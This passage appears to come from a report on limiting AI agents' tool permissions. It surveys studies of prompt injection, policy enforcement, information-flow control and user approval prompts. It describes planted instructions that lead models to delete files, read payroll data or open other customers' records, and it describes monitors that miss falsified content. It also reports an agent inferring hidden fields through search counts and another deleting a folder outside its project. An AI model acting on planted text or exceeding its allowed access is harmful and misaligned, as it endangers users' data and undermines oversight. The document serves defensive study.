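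The assistant can't get around the check by inventing a balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature. It also can't skip the $1,000 condition, because Chase tests it directly.

The language model in step 2 is the only part of the check that might interpret the same task differently from one run to the next. PAuth restricts it to a small subset of Python and rejects programs that break the rules. If the retries also fail, the server treats every call as unexpected and asks the user about it. A translation mistake is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary question than an unwanted payment, though a wrong program could still permit a wrong call.

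An envelope proves where a value came from, but not that the user meant that value. In one test task, the user asks the assistant to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The bank's rule finds a recent incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund only to its sender. If two people had each sent 10.00, the rule could select the wrong sender even with every signature valid.

### What would happen to Acme's note

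PAuth can calculate a quarter of a balance but not a summary, which a model could write in countless ways. For any value that a model must produce, it uses a placeholder that no actual value can match. If the account manager asked her assistant to summarise the thread and save the summary as a note, the customer-records service would therefore stop and prompt her about the text.

That question could help the account manager catch the false note, because she would see the words before the service saved them. But she would have to notice the error, and PAuth wouldn't reduce the number of prompts she gets on this task.

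The assistant could avoid the interruption by reading the thread first and then submitting a second task with the exact note highlighted. She would approve that text before signing the new task. This only moves the decision earlier, because a misled model could put the false note in the highlighted text.

### The AuthBench results

The researchers tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of tasks they built from AgentDojo, a common test environment for prompt injection. AuthBench has 100 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping. They also wrote 634 calls that went outside those tasks by changing a recipient or amount, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition.

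The first version of the study reported no errors. The August 2026 revision also shows how much the wording of the tasks mattered:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks with every necessary detail stated | All 100 finished without a question to the user |
| The same set with the original wording | 71 finished without a question |
| 634 calls outside the task | PAuth accepted none automatically |

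The other 29 original tasks left out a value or required the assistant to look for it elsewhere. In one, the assistant had to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" in Slack, using her details from a message. The revised version gave her name, her email address and two channels. PAuth's question about the original was justified because "necessary" doesn't identify a channel, but it would still interrupt a user.

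The researchers rewrote the tasks themselves. They argue that current models could do the rewriting before submitting a task, which seems plausible for many of the examples. But the 100% result doesn't measure how often an assistant would fill in the right details, or how often users would notice the wrong ones.

The 634 successes show that PAuth recognised the calls as outside the task, but not that people would reject them. PAuth asks the user to approve an unexpected call instead of refusing it outright, and the study had no human participants. If users mistakenly approved one in 20 of these requests, about 32 of the 634 calls would go through.

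The results for translation into rules are still encouraging. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no missing or extra operations. GPT-4.1 wrote the programs for the main test, and three other models produced correct programs for every task they received. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, so price would rarely rule it out for a bank transfer.

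### What PAuth requires from users and servers

PAuth assumes that the task has one clear meaning. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem for the assistant and user to settle beforehand. This division is reasonable for designing a protocol, but much of the difficulty of office work is in resolving that ambiguity. For example, a request to "bring Acme's record up to date" gives no rule for deciding which changes it covers.

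Every participating server also needs a model that can translate the task correctly. The researchers say that nobody can inject instructions into this model because it has no access to outside data. But it receives the other connected servers' tool definitions, so a hostile server might try to influence it through those. The 634 test calls did not include attacks of this kind.

PAuth also relies on the servers to report their own data truthfully. It prevents an assistant from changing the balance Citi reports, but it does not prevent Citi from reporting a false one. It does not specify what should happen if the balance changes between the lookup and the payment.

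The loss of privacy may be the hardest part for companies to accept. A server can't check whether a call fits the task unless it can read the task. In the banking example, Chase learns why the user is making the payment and can see her Citi balance. The prototype goes further and sends each task to every connected server. If the account manager asks her assistant to reject Birch's offer and accept Acme's, an unrelated travel-booking server would also receive that request.

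Servers can adopt PAuth one at a time, and the prototype works with existing MCP assistants. But a server that has not adopted PAuth does not check calls or sign its results, so a customer-records service that uses PAuth couldn't verify a value from a mail server that doesn't use it.

The protection also depends on which company runs the check. The prototype runs inside each MCP server, so if a third party operates the account manager's tool server, that third party enforces the limits, while the SaaS provider still accepts a broad upstream token. The researchers recommend that highly sensitive websites adopt PAuth directly. For others, they suggest a trusted proxy that stores OAuth tokens and checks calls before passing them on. Tokens could be stolen from such a proxy, as they could from any other tool server operator.

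### Replaying one request under four kinds of permission

Researchers supplied PAuth's test calls, so the tests don't show what a model would do after reading a malicious message. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this by having models choose calls and then varying the permission.

In a typical scenario, the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, which contains an instruction to delete the file. The model may respond by calling the deletion tool. Hagverdiyev saves that call, resets the files and submits the same call under each kind of permission, a method called paired replay. Without it, the model might try to delete the file in one run and read it in another, and the results could differ because of the model's choice instead of the permission.

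The main experiment covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models running on a local computer faced each scenario ten times. After they read the planted text, about a third of their valid decisions were calls outside the task, 2,054 in total. These are the results for those same calls:

| Permission | What limited the call | Harmful calls that ran |
|---|---|---|
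| Broad token | No limit on the action or item | 1,649 |
| Scoped token | A list of allowed actions and items | 0 |
| Scoped token with DPoP | The same list, plus proof that the caller held the right key | 0 |
| Open Policy Agent | The same limits, checked by a separate rules program | 0 |

With the broad token, the share of valid decisions that led to harm ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other 405 calls outside the task failed for different reasons, including one request for a calendar that didn't exist. Counting only the model's bad decisions would therefore have overstated the harm. The benefit of the narrower permissions would also have looked too large if those failures had been counted as successful defences.

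Limiting which items the model could access mattered as well as limiting which actions it could take. In one scenario, the user asked about `inventory.csv`, but planted text contained an instruction to read `payroll.csv`. A permission to read only `inventory.csv` stopped the leak, which a general read-only permission would have allowed because both calls used the same reading tool.

A correctly enforced list should produce these zeros, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. DPoP and the separate rules program showed no extra benefit because the scoped token had already stopped every harmful call in this test. DPoP protects against stolen tokens, which the main experiment didn't include.

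### Whether the narrower permissions got in the way

None of the three narrower arrangements refused a call that the task allowed. But Hagverdiyev measured only whether the model continued safely after a refusal, not whether it finished the task. A model passed if it made an allowed call or stopped using tools, so it could pass and still give the user a wrong summary. Between 54% and 100% of these attempts passed, depending on the model and the kind of permission.

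A smaller experiment did measure task completion, using six AgentDojo tasks and one small model:

| Planted instruction? | Permission | Tasks completed | Attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Broad | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| No | Scoped | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Yes | Broad | 5 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Yes | Scoped | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

These figures provide no evidence that the narrower permission reduced task completion. But the model failed most of the tasks even without an attack, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction.

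The attacks might also succeed less often against a stronger assistant than they did against the small models. In an additional test, two larger hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, made 487 valid decisions after reading planted text, and none went outside the task. This suggests that the larger models resist simple planted instructions, but it left no harmful calls to test the permissions against.

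The experiment's most important limitation is that it didn't test whether software could produce the list of allowed actions and items from a user's request, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list for each scenario in advance. The lists also left some arguments and the number of calls unrestricted. In an earlier trial, a model made the same legitimate payment twice, and the permission allowed both.

### What the two studies establish together

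The two studies cover different parts of the problem:

| | PAuth | Paired replay |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the permission | Each server derives it from the task | Researcher writes it |
| What it limits | The tool, its arguments and any conditions | The action and the item |
| Source of the bad calls | Researchers write them | Models choose them after reading planted text |
| What happens to a bad call | The server asks the user | The service refuses it |
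| Result | 634 of 634 calls sent to the user | 0 of 2,054 calls ran |

Paired replay and PAuth together provide good evidence that a server can enforce a narrow permission once someone has defined it correctly. Paired replay shows this with calls that misled models chose. PAuth shows that software can also enforce limits on values it obtains during a task. Neither shows that a system can derive the right permission from an ordinary request and let the assistant finish the work while an attacker interferes.

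*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing that combination, and its results are much weaker. The system uses a model to turn the user's message into a temporary permission, then hides unnecessary tools and checks each call. Tests with three open-weight models included 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request. In those trials, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts but carried out none of them.

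The system was also hard to use. It finished none of 108 harmless trials without a further step, and only 36 produced a draft that someone could review. The unsafe drafts usually appeared because the model had dropped a limit on an amount or item. Enforcement could work as designed and still accept the wrong draft, because the permission it enforced was wrong.

### Can software derive the right permission from a request?

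There is a good argument for setting an AI assistant's permissions task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An assistant receives its task as text, so software can calculate a new set of permissions for each one.

The available measurements suggest that models identify the general purpose of a request more accurately than its limits. In a separate test with 55 tasks per model, Zhu and Wang found that models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact limits on items in only 18% to 58%. For the Acme task, such a model would probably identify the account manager's request as adding a note, but might not restrict the permission to Acme's record.

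Choosing tools also becomes harder as tasks grow. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, asked GPT-4o whether each requested tool suited a task:

| Tools the task needed | Correct decisions | Necessary tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

Most of the decline came from the model refusing tools that the task needed. Refusal is usually safer than excessive permission, but users may then restore a broad scope to get their work done. On another dataset with more explicit descriptions of each action, the model approved 86% of the necessary tools even when a task needed three. Like PAuth's revised tasks, this result suggests that clearer requests can make a large difference.

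GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. However, *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed while granting others that were sensitive or unused. Making such a model stricter could remove some of the excess permissions, but it would also block more of the work.

Some requests don't contain enough information to determine the right permission. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test set of 100 workplace tasks, includes cases where an action depends on someone's consent, the identity of a record or a newer rule that overrides an older one. In 39 tasks, the assistant must look up one piece of information before it can search for another. A system that fixes the permission before these lookups has to guess or ask.

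Even a clear task may have more than one smallest permission. To find Acme's latest contract, an assistant might read one shared folder or search the attachments in one email thread. Either would be enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that there is no standard rule for choosing between such options and recommends showing them to whoever approves the access. The options can differ greatly in reach. A Microsoft scale for rating permissions gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 functions of Microsoft's services and one that reaches 355.

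Permission is also harder to derive when the user's request depends on someone else's text. Zhu and Wang derive permission only from the user's own message, so text in an attachment can't expand it. This works for "summarise this attachment" but not for "do what Acme's buyer asks in the latest email", because the email determines the task. The system can't derive the permission without relying on the email, and relying on it lets an outsider help write the permission.

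Splitting the work can help with such requests. When a task involves finding duplicate records and deleting one, Zhu and Wang first let the assistant only search and show the results. Once the user chooses a record, the assistant receives permission to delete that record only. The same approach would let the account manager's assistant read the buyer's email and describe the request before she approved a particular change.

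Software can therefore derive permissions fairly reliably from requests that state the action, the items and any values or calculations, but not yet from the incomplete requests people often make at work. A derived permission is safest inside a fixed limit that it can never expand, as in Zhu and Wang's design. If the model then misunderstands the account manager's request, the assistant may keep more access than it needs, but it can't gain access beyond that limit.

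## Checking each tool call against a policy

A limit on what an assistant may do has no effect unless a program, called the enforcement point, checks each tool call against it. The enforcement point runs outside the model and compares each call with a policy, a set of written rules, before the call takes effect. It then allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. An instruction hidden in an email can change which call the model makes, but it can't change the result of a check such as comparing two customer names.

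Policy checks work only if every tool call passes through the enforcement point. If an employee has set up her own second connection between the assistant and the customer records, a misled model can use it to bypass the checks.

### Where to put the enforcement point

The check can run in the assistant, in a gateway that the company places between its assistants and their tool servers, in the tool server, or at the SaaS provider. Any of these can stop a misled model. They differ in what happens when an attacker controls something else:

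| Placement | Attacker controls the assistant's software | Attacker controls the tool server | Attacker has copied an upstream token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Company gateway | Holds, if the assistant has no other route | Fails | Fails |
| Tool server | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| SaaS provider | Holds | Holds | Holds |

"Holds" means the attacker can make only the calls the policy permits. No placement holds against an attacker who controls the enforcement point.

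The SaaS provider is in the strongest position to enforce a policy because every request for its data reaches it, including those made with a stolen token. But it receives only the calls to its own service, while the assistant and the gateway can monitor calls to several. A company worried about both stolen tokens and misled models therefore needs firm limits at the provider and rules about combinations of services closer to the assistant.

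Splitting the tool server in two can protect against some break-ins to it. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts a small gate in front of the program that carries out the calls. For a sensitive call, the gate requires a short-lived permit tied to the sender, the operation and a recent check that the expected program is running. The permit covers only what both the assistant's policy and the operator's policy allow. In simulated tests, the gate blocked every type of attack and let every harmless task finish, but it raised the 95th-percentile response time for allowed calls by 25.7%. The gate checks only incoming calls, so if the program behind it stores upstream tokens, an intruder in that program may be able to call the SaaS provider directly.

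### One policy for the Acme task

A policy for the Acme task could look like this:

```text
refuse every call unless a rule below covers it

allow read_thread
    if thread = "Acme delivery dates"

allow add_note
    if customer = "Acme"
    and notes added during this task = 0
    and text has at most 1,000 characters

ask about send_email
    if every recipient's address ends in "@acme.example"
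```

Suppose the model calls `add_note` for Acme with the text "Client asked for revised delivery dates." The customer matches, the assistant has not added a note yet, and the text has 40 characters. The enforcement point forwards the call and raises the count to one.

Suppose a planted sentence leads the model to call `open_record` for Birch. The token's `records:edit` scope allows that call, but no rule in the policy does, so the enforcement point blocks it. It would also block an email to the attacker's address, without prompting the account manager.

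A false note about Acme would still pass, because the rules don't check whether the text is true. Two studies measured this kind of gap. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an external monitor prevented every deletion outside the permitted files in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 confused-deputy trials, the assistant deleted a file it had permission to delete. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), 14 of 312 attacks on two small models got past the monitor, and all 14 involved falsified content in a task the policy allowed.

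Companies can run these rules on a general policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent (OPA), which receives facts about a call and returns a decision. In Cedar, one matching rule that forbids a call overrides all rules that permit it. The engine relies on the facts it receives, so if other software mislabels Birch's record as Acme's, a correct rule produces the wrong decision.

### Progent and rules that change during a task

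For some tasks, the permissions an agent needs become clear only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that recipient.

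Progent uses a solver, software that tests logical conditions, to compare each proposed policy with the previous one. It applies changes that only remove permissions, but any change that adds permissions needs approval. This prevents a planted instruction from adding the tool for sending email without approval.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while agents completed about as many tasks as without it. On another benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the policy, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote, not from human review. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

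The main weakness is the model that writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to relax the rules. The solver would detect the change, but the approver would still have to recognise it as an attack.

### Security and lost work in the out-of-band study

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, August 2026) describes a proxy that can filter both tool requests and their results. Before a call, it can refuse, hold or narrow the request. Afterwards, it can remove records and fields or mask passwords before the model receives the result. The data owner sets the widest permission, and the policy for a particular assistant can only reduce it.

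The researchers, who work at Redpanda Data, tested four models on 71 tasks with mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two services for tracking work. In one arrangement, the models only received written rules about handling data. In the other, they received the same rules and worked through the proxy:

| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
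| A forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any recorded security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Model fulfilled the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Model finished allowed work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the written rules, the models repeated exact protected values in 3.7% of answers, compared with 27.5% without them. But they still received protected data about as often with the rules as without them.

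The fall in fulfilled requests overstates how much legitimate work the proxy blocked. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the user wanted something the policy was supposed to refuse or hold, and all 12 counted as unfulfilled. Models completed 71.7% of the tasks in which the proxy narrowed the exchange and 90.0% of those it left alone. The last group had only five tasks, too few to show how often the proxy would disrupt ordinary work.

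Filtering inside records provided much of the protection. With one model, controls on whole records prevented a failure in only 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and the full set of filters raised it to 100%. A gateway that only allows or refuses calls would not provide that improvement. But filtering fields requires knowing what a result contains, and Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular servers described their output.

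### FIDES and CaMeL: rules about where data may go

Information-flow rules depend on where the data in a call came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, presented FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read it. Text derived from two sources has only the readers that both sources share:

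```text
readers(Acme thread)         = {sales staff, Acme}
readers(Birch record)        = {sales staff}
readers(text from both)      = {sales staff}
```

If a planted message leads the model to put Birch's prices in an email to Acme, FIDES blocks the email because Acme isn't on the list. The same rule can cover notes that Acme's staff read through a customer portal, because adding a note counts as sending its text to Acme.

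For other actions with consequences, FIDES requires that untrusted data did not influence the decision to act. Applied simply, this would block the Acme note, because the model has to read an outsider's messages first. FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted data from the main model:

1. The tool server returns the 12 messages, and FIDES stores them under a name such as `thread_1`. The main model sees only the name.
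2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes a summary, which FIDES stores as `summary_1`.
3. The main model calls `add_note` with "Acme" as the customer and `summary_1` as the text.

A hidden instruction can distort the summary, but it can't make the main model open Birch's record. The policy's author can also require the note's text to be trusted, in which case the account manager has to approve the note. Without that requirement, a false note can pass the policy check.

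CaMeL also uses two models. Its main model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside data arrives, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). An interpreter runs the program, records each value's source and permitted readers, and checks a policy at every tool call. Planning in advance suits the Acme summary but not a request to do whatever Acme's buyer asks. In such cases, FIDES lets the main model read hidden data but then restricts what the model can do next.

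These guarantees depend on correct labels and a correct implementation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes holes in CaMeL's defences and kinds of task that require looser rules.

### What information-flow rules cost

CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that such systems reduce performance on that benchmark by up to 30%. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve each consequential action.

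They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks finished without approval | Approvals needed for all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Adds labels and flow rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | 59.1% | About 17 |

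Part of Prudentia's advantage comes from asking the user about the data instead of each action. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email also contains a planted instruction, one mistaken approval would let it through along with the jobs. The study assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

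Tracking labels also takes time. In *Flowsh* (2026), which applies flow rules to an agent's command line, office-style tasks took 25% longer and used 55% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This would hardly matter for an assistant that handles a few customer notes a day.

### Harmful sequences of allowed calls

A series of tool calls can meet Willison's three conditions for stealing data even if the policy allows each call individually. A rule based only on the current call can't catch this, so the enforcement point has to keep a history of earlier calls.

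Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record which messages and results could have influenced each action. They write policies in Datalog, a language for logical rules. One rule blocks the dangerous combination:

```text
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One policy rule blocks an action if it sends data outside, depends on untrusted input and carries secret data. Other rules track untrusted input and secret data from step to step, so the check still works after the assistant summarises or rewrites the text. The assistant can still email a summary of a public document, because the rule blocks only actions that meet all three conditions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system was about as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks.

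Repeated calls can also cause harm. A rule that lets the assistant open any one customer record would let it open all 5,000, one after another. With a cap of 50 records a day, opening them all would take 100 days, which gives someone time to notice.

An agent can infer protected data by combining answers that each look harmless. In the study by Millstone and colleagues, one agent couldn't see a protected email field but could filter records by it. It worked out parts of the addresses by trying different search terms and reading how many records matched, even though the proxy correctly removed the field from every result. Limiting such searches might have helped, but the researchers didn't test this.

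History rules also fail if the history is incomplete. An assistant might read Birch's prices in the morning and email them in a new conversation that afternoon. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that records disclosures across tasks. A company gateway could do the same for every service connected through it, though the record would contain sensitive details about employees' work.

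### Accounts and keys that the assistant acquires

Some calls give the assistant new access. Suppose the account manager asks it to connect a reporting tool, and it creates a key for the customer-records service. The policy may allow this, but the key might come with her full rights even though the tool only needs to read one report.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, treat receiving a resource and being allowed to use it as separate decisions. In their design, a broker handles each acquisition in six steps:

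1. **Propose.** The assistant asks for a resource, such as a key that can read one report.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside any money or quota the request needs.
3. **Dispatch.** It sends the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** It stores the new key where the assistant can't use it.
5. **Resolve.** It finds out from the provider what the key can actually do.
6. **Activate.** It checks those abilities, and everything the assistant already holds, against the policy.

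If the key can edit customer records, activation fails even though the provider created the key as advertised. If activation succeeds, the broker keeps the key, gives the assistant only a reference to it, and checks the policy again before each use.

A policy that considers everything the assistant holds can set rules that a list of permitted actions can't express. A company might let an assistant hold a key for reading private data or one for publishing to a website, but never both. It might also permit only one helper agent at a time, which would stop an assistant from collecting four free ones through separate sign-ups. A refund doesn't count as giving up access, because the provider may return the money without disabling the key.

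In tests on recorded sequences, the rules accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another test connected MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without permission. The researchers chose the cases, so the results show that the rules work as designed but not how often assistants acquire too much.

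The hardest requirement to meet is getting reliable facts from providers. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of material from five outside sources, and none supplied everything required for an activation decision. If a broker can't determine what a new key permits, it must keep the key quarantined, which is safe but leaves the reporting tool unconnected.

### Who writes the policy

The enforcement point applies whatever rules it has, including bad ones. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for rules that depend on earlier calls, points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with scenarios written by someone other than the rules' author. This makes sense because an author who overlooked a danger will probably forget to test for it.

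The two levels in the design by Millstone and colleagues suggest a sensible division of work. The team responsible for customer records knows which fields are confidential, so it sets the outer limit. The team that builds the sales assistant knows what the assistant is for and can narrow that limit. A mistake by the second team can't expose more data than the first team allowed.

Asking users to write the rules has been less successful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Some of them set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent was about to act.

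Such rules also need software that recognises which tools delete or send things. Yan tested a model that classified tools using their names, descriptions and inputs. It missed 14% of the tools that performed a kind of action a rule should have blocked. The descriptions in that test were ordinary, but a dishonest operator could write misleading ones, so a company should have someone check the classification of any tool that can delete, send or spend.

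### How often people approve what they should refuse

Everyone in Yan's study supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
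|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model reviews each action and asks about some | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Users set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

In the second design, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved nearly half of them when prompted, so better detection alone would not have helped.

The exact rates may not carry over to real accounts, because the participants risked none of their own money or data and some of the actions seemed useful. For example, 88% of those who had to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the third design after random assignment, which makes its poor result less certain.

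Frequent prompts make careful decisions harder. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

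Choosing "always allow" stops the prompts but widens the permission. A user who chooses it for one email may also be approving every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that only one approach, prompting the user according to the risk of each action, was claimed to offer both few prompts and strong security. No product had adopted it.

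*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* suggests saving approval prompts for decisions that rules can't make and triggering them when untrusted data has influenced a call. It also recommends a fixed limit on the number of prompts, so that an attacker can't wear the user down. Each approval should cover only the exact call the user saw. Otherwise, a misled model could get approval for a harmless note and then change its text.

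### Permissions of graded breadth in "Options, Not Clicks"

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, May 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that runs on the user's side and offers approval options that fall between "once" and "always". For each tool call, it works out where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does to it. If an earlier approval covers all four, the call runs; otherwise, the user sees several options.

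Suppose the assistant wants to email a delivery schedule to Acme. The choices might be:

- Send this file to this person once.
- Always allow this file to go to this person.
- Always allow files from the Acme folder to go to anyone at Acme.

The account manager's choice becomes a rule. If she picks the third option, the assistant can send the next Acme file without a prompt, but sending a file from the Birch folder triggers a new one. She can also set a ban in ordinary words, such as "never send contracts outside the company", which overrides every approval. ConLeash tracks sensitive data even when the assistant changes its form, so compressing a contract before emailing it doesn't get around the ban.

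The researchers first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of calls, which a model had generated and the researchers had reviewed. It made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. They then replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had previously approved:

| Method | Calls caught |
|---|---|
| ConLeash | 278 of 291 |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, in which a model judges each call | 6 of 291 |
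| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0 of 291 |

The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They acknowledge that auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not for actions that exceed an earlier approval. In one case, auto mode let an agent working in one project delete a folder in another because it treated the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

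Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The higher rate is less worrying than it would normally be because each lasting permission in ConLeash had a limited scope, and another prompt appeared when a call exceeded it. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it. Before the study, 13 of them had said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, so narrower lasting options probably suit how people already behave.

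The study is small, and choosing a sensible scope isn't the same as refusing a harmful call. Yan's participants also saw plain descriptions of the data, recipient or amount, and they still approved many actions nobody had requested. ConLeash would also need to be faster. Checking the rules took 8.2 milliseconds, but the model that classified each call took 4.69 seconds. That model's mistakes could also cause missed or needless prompts. The design assumes that tool servers are honest and doesn't address stolen upstream tokens.

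### Gateways that collect broad credentials

A company gateway can store the upstream tokens so that third-party tool servers never need them. The proxy by Millstone and colleagues similarly keeps credentials away from the assistant. But a break-in at the gateway exposes every service connected through it, and the gateway's policy doesn't restrict anyone who has stolen the tokens.

If an outside firm runs the gateway, the company has replaced several operators with one that can reach everything. That may still be an improvement if the firm is much more careful than the operators it replaces. The company should ask the firm the same questions about its staff, suppliers and token storage that it would ask a tool server's operator.

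A gateway can also check calls and pass them on without storing any upstream tokens. An intruder in the gateway could read the messages and server tokens that passed through during the break-in, but wouldn't find a store of long-lived tokens for every account. The tool servers would still hold their own upstream tokens, so this design protects better against misled models than against careless tool server operators.

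If the gateway has to hold upstream tokens, token exchange can keep them short-lived. The company should also narrow the tokens' scopes at the SaaS provider before relying on the gateway's rules.
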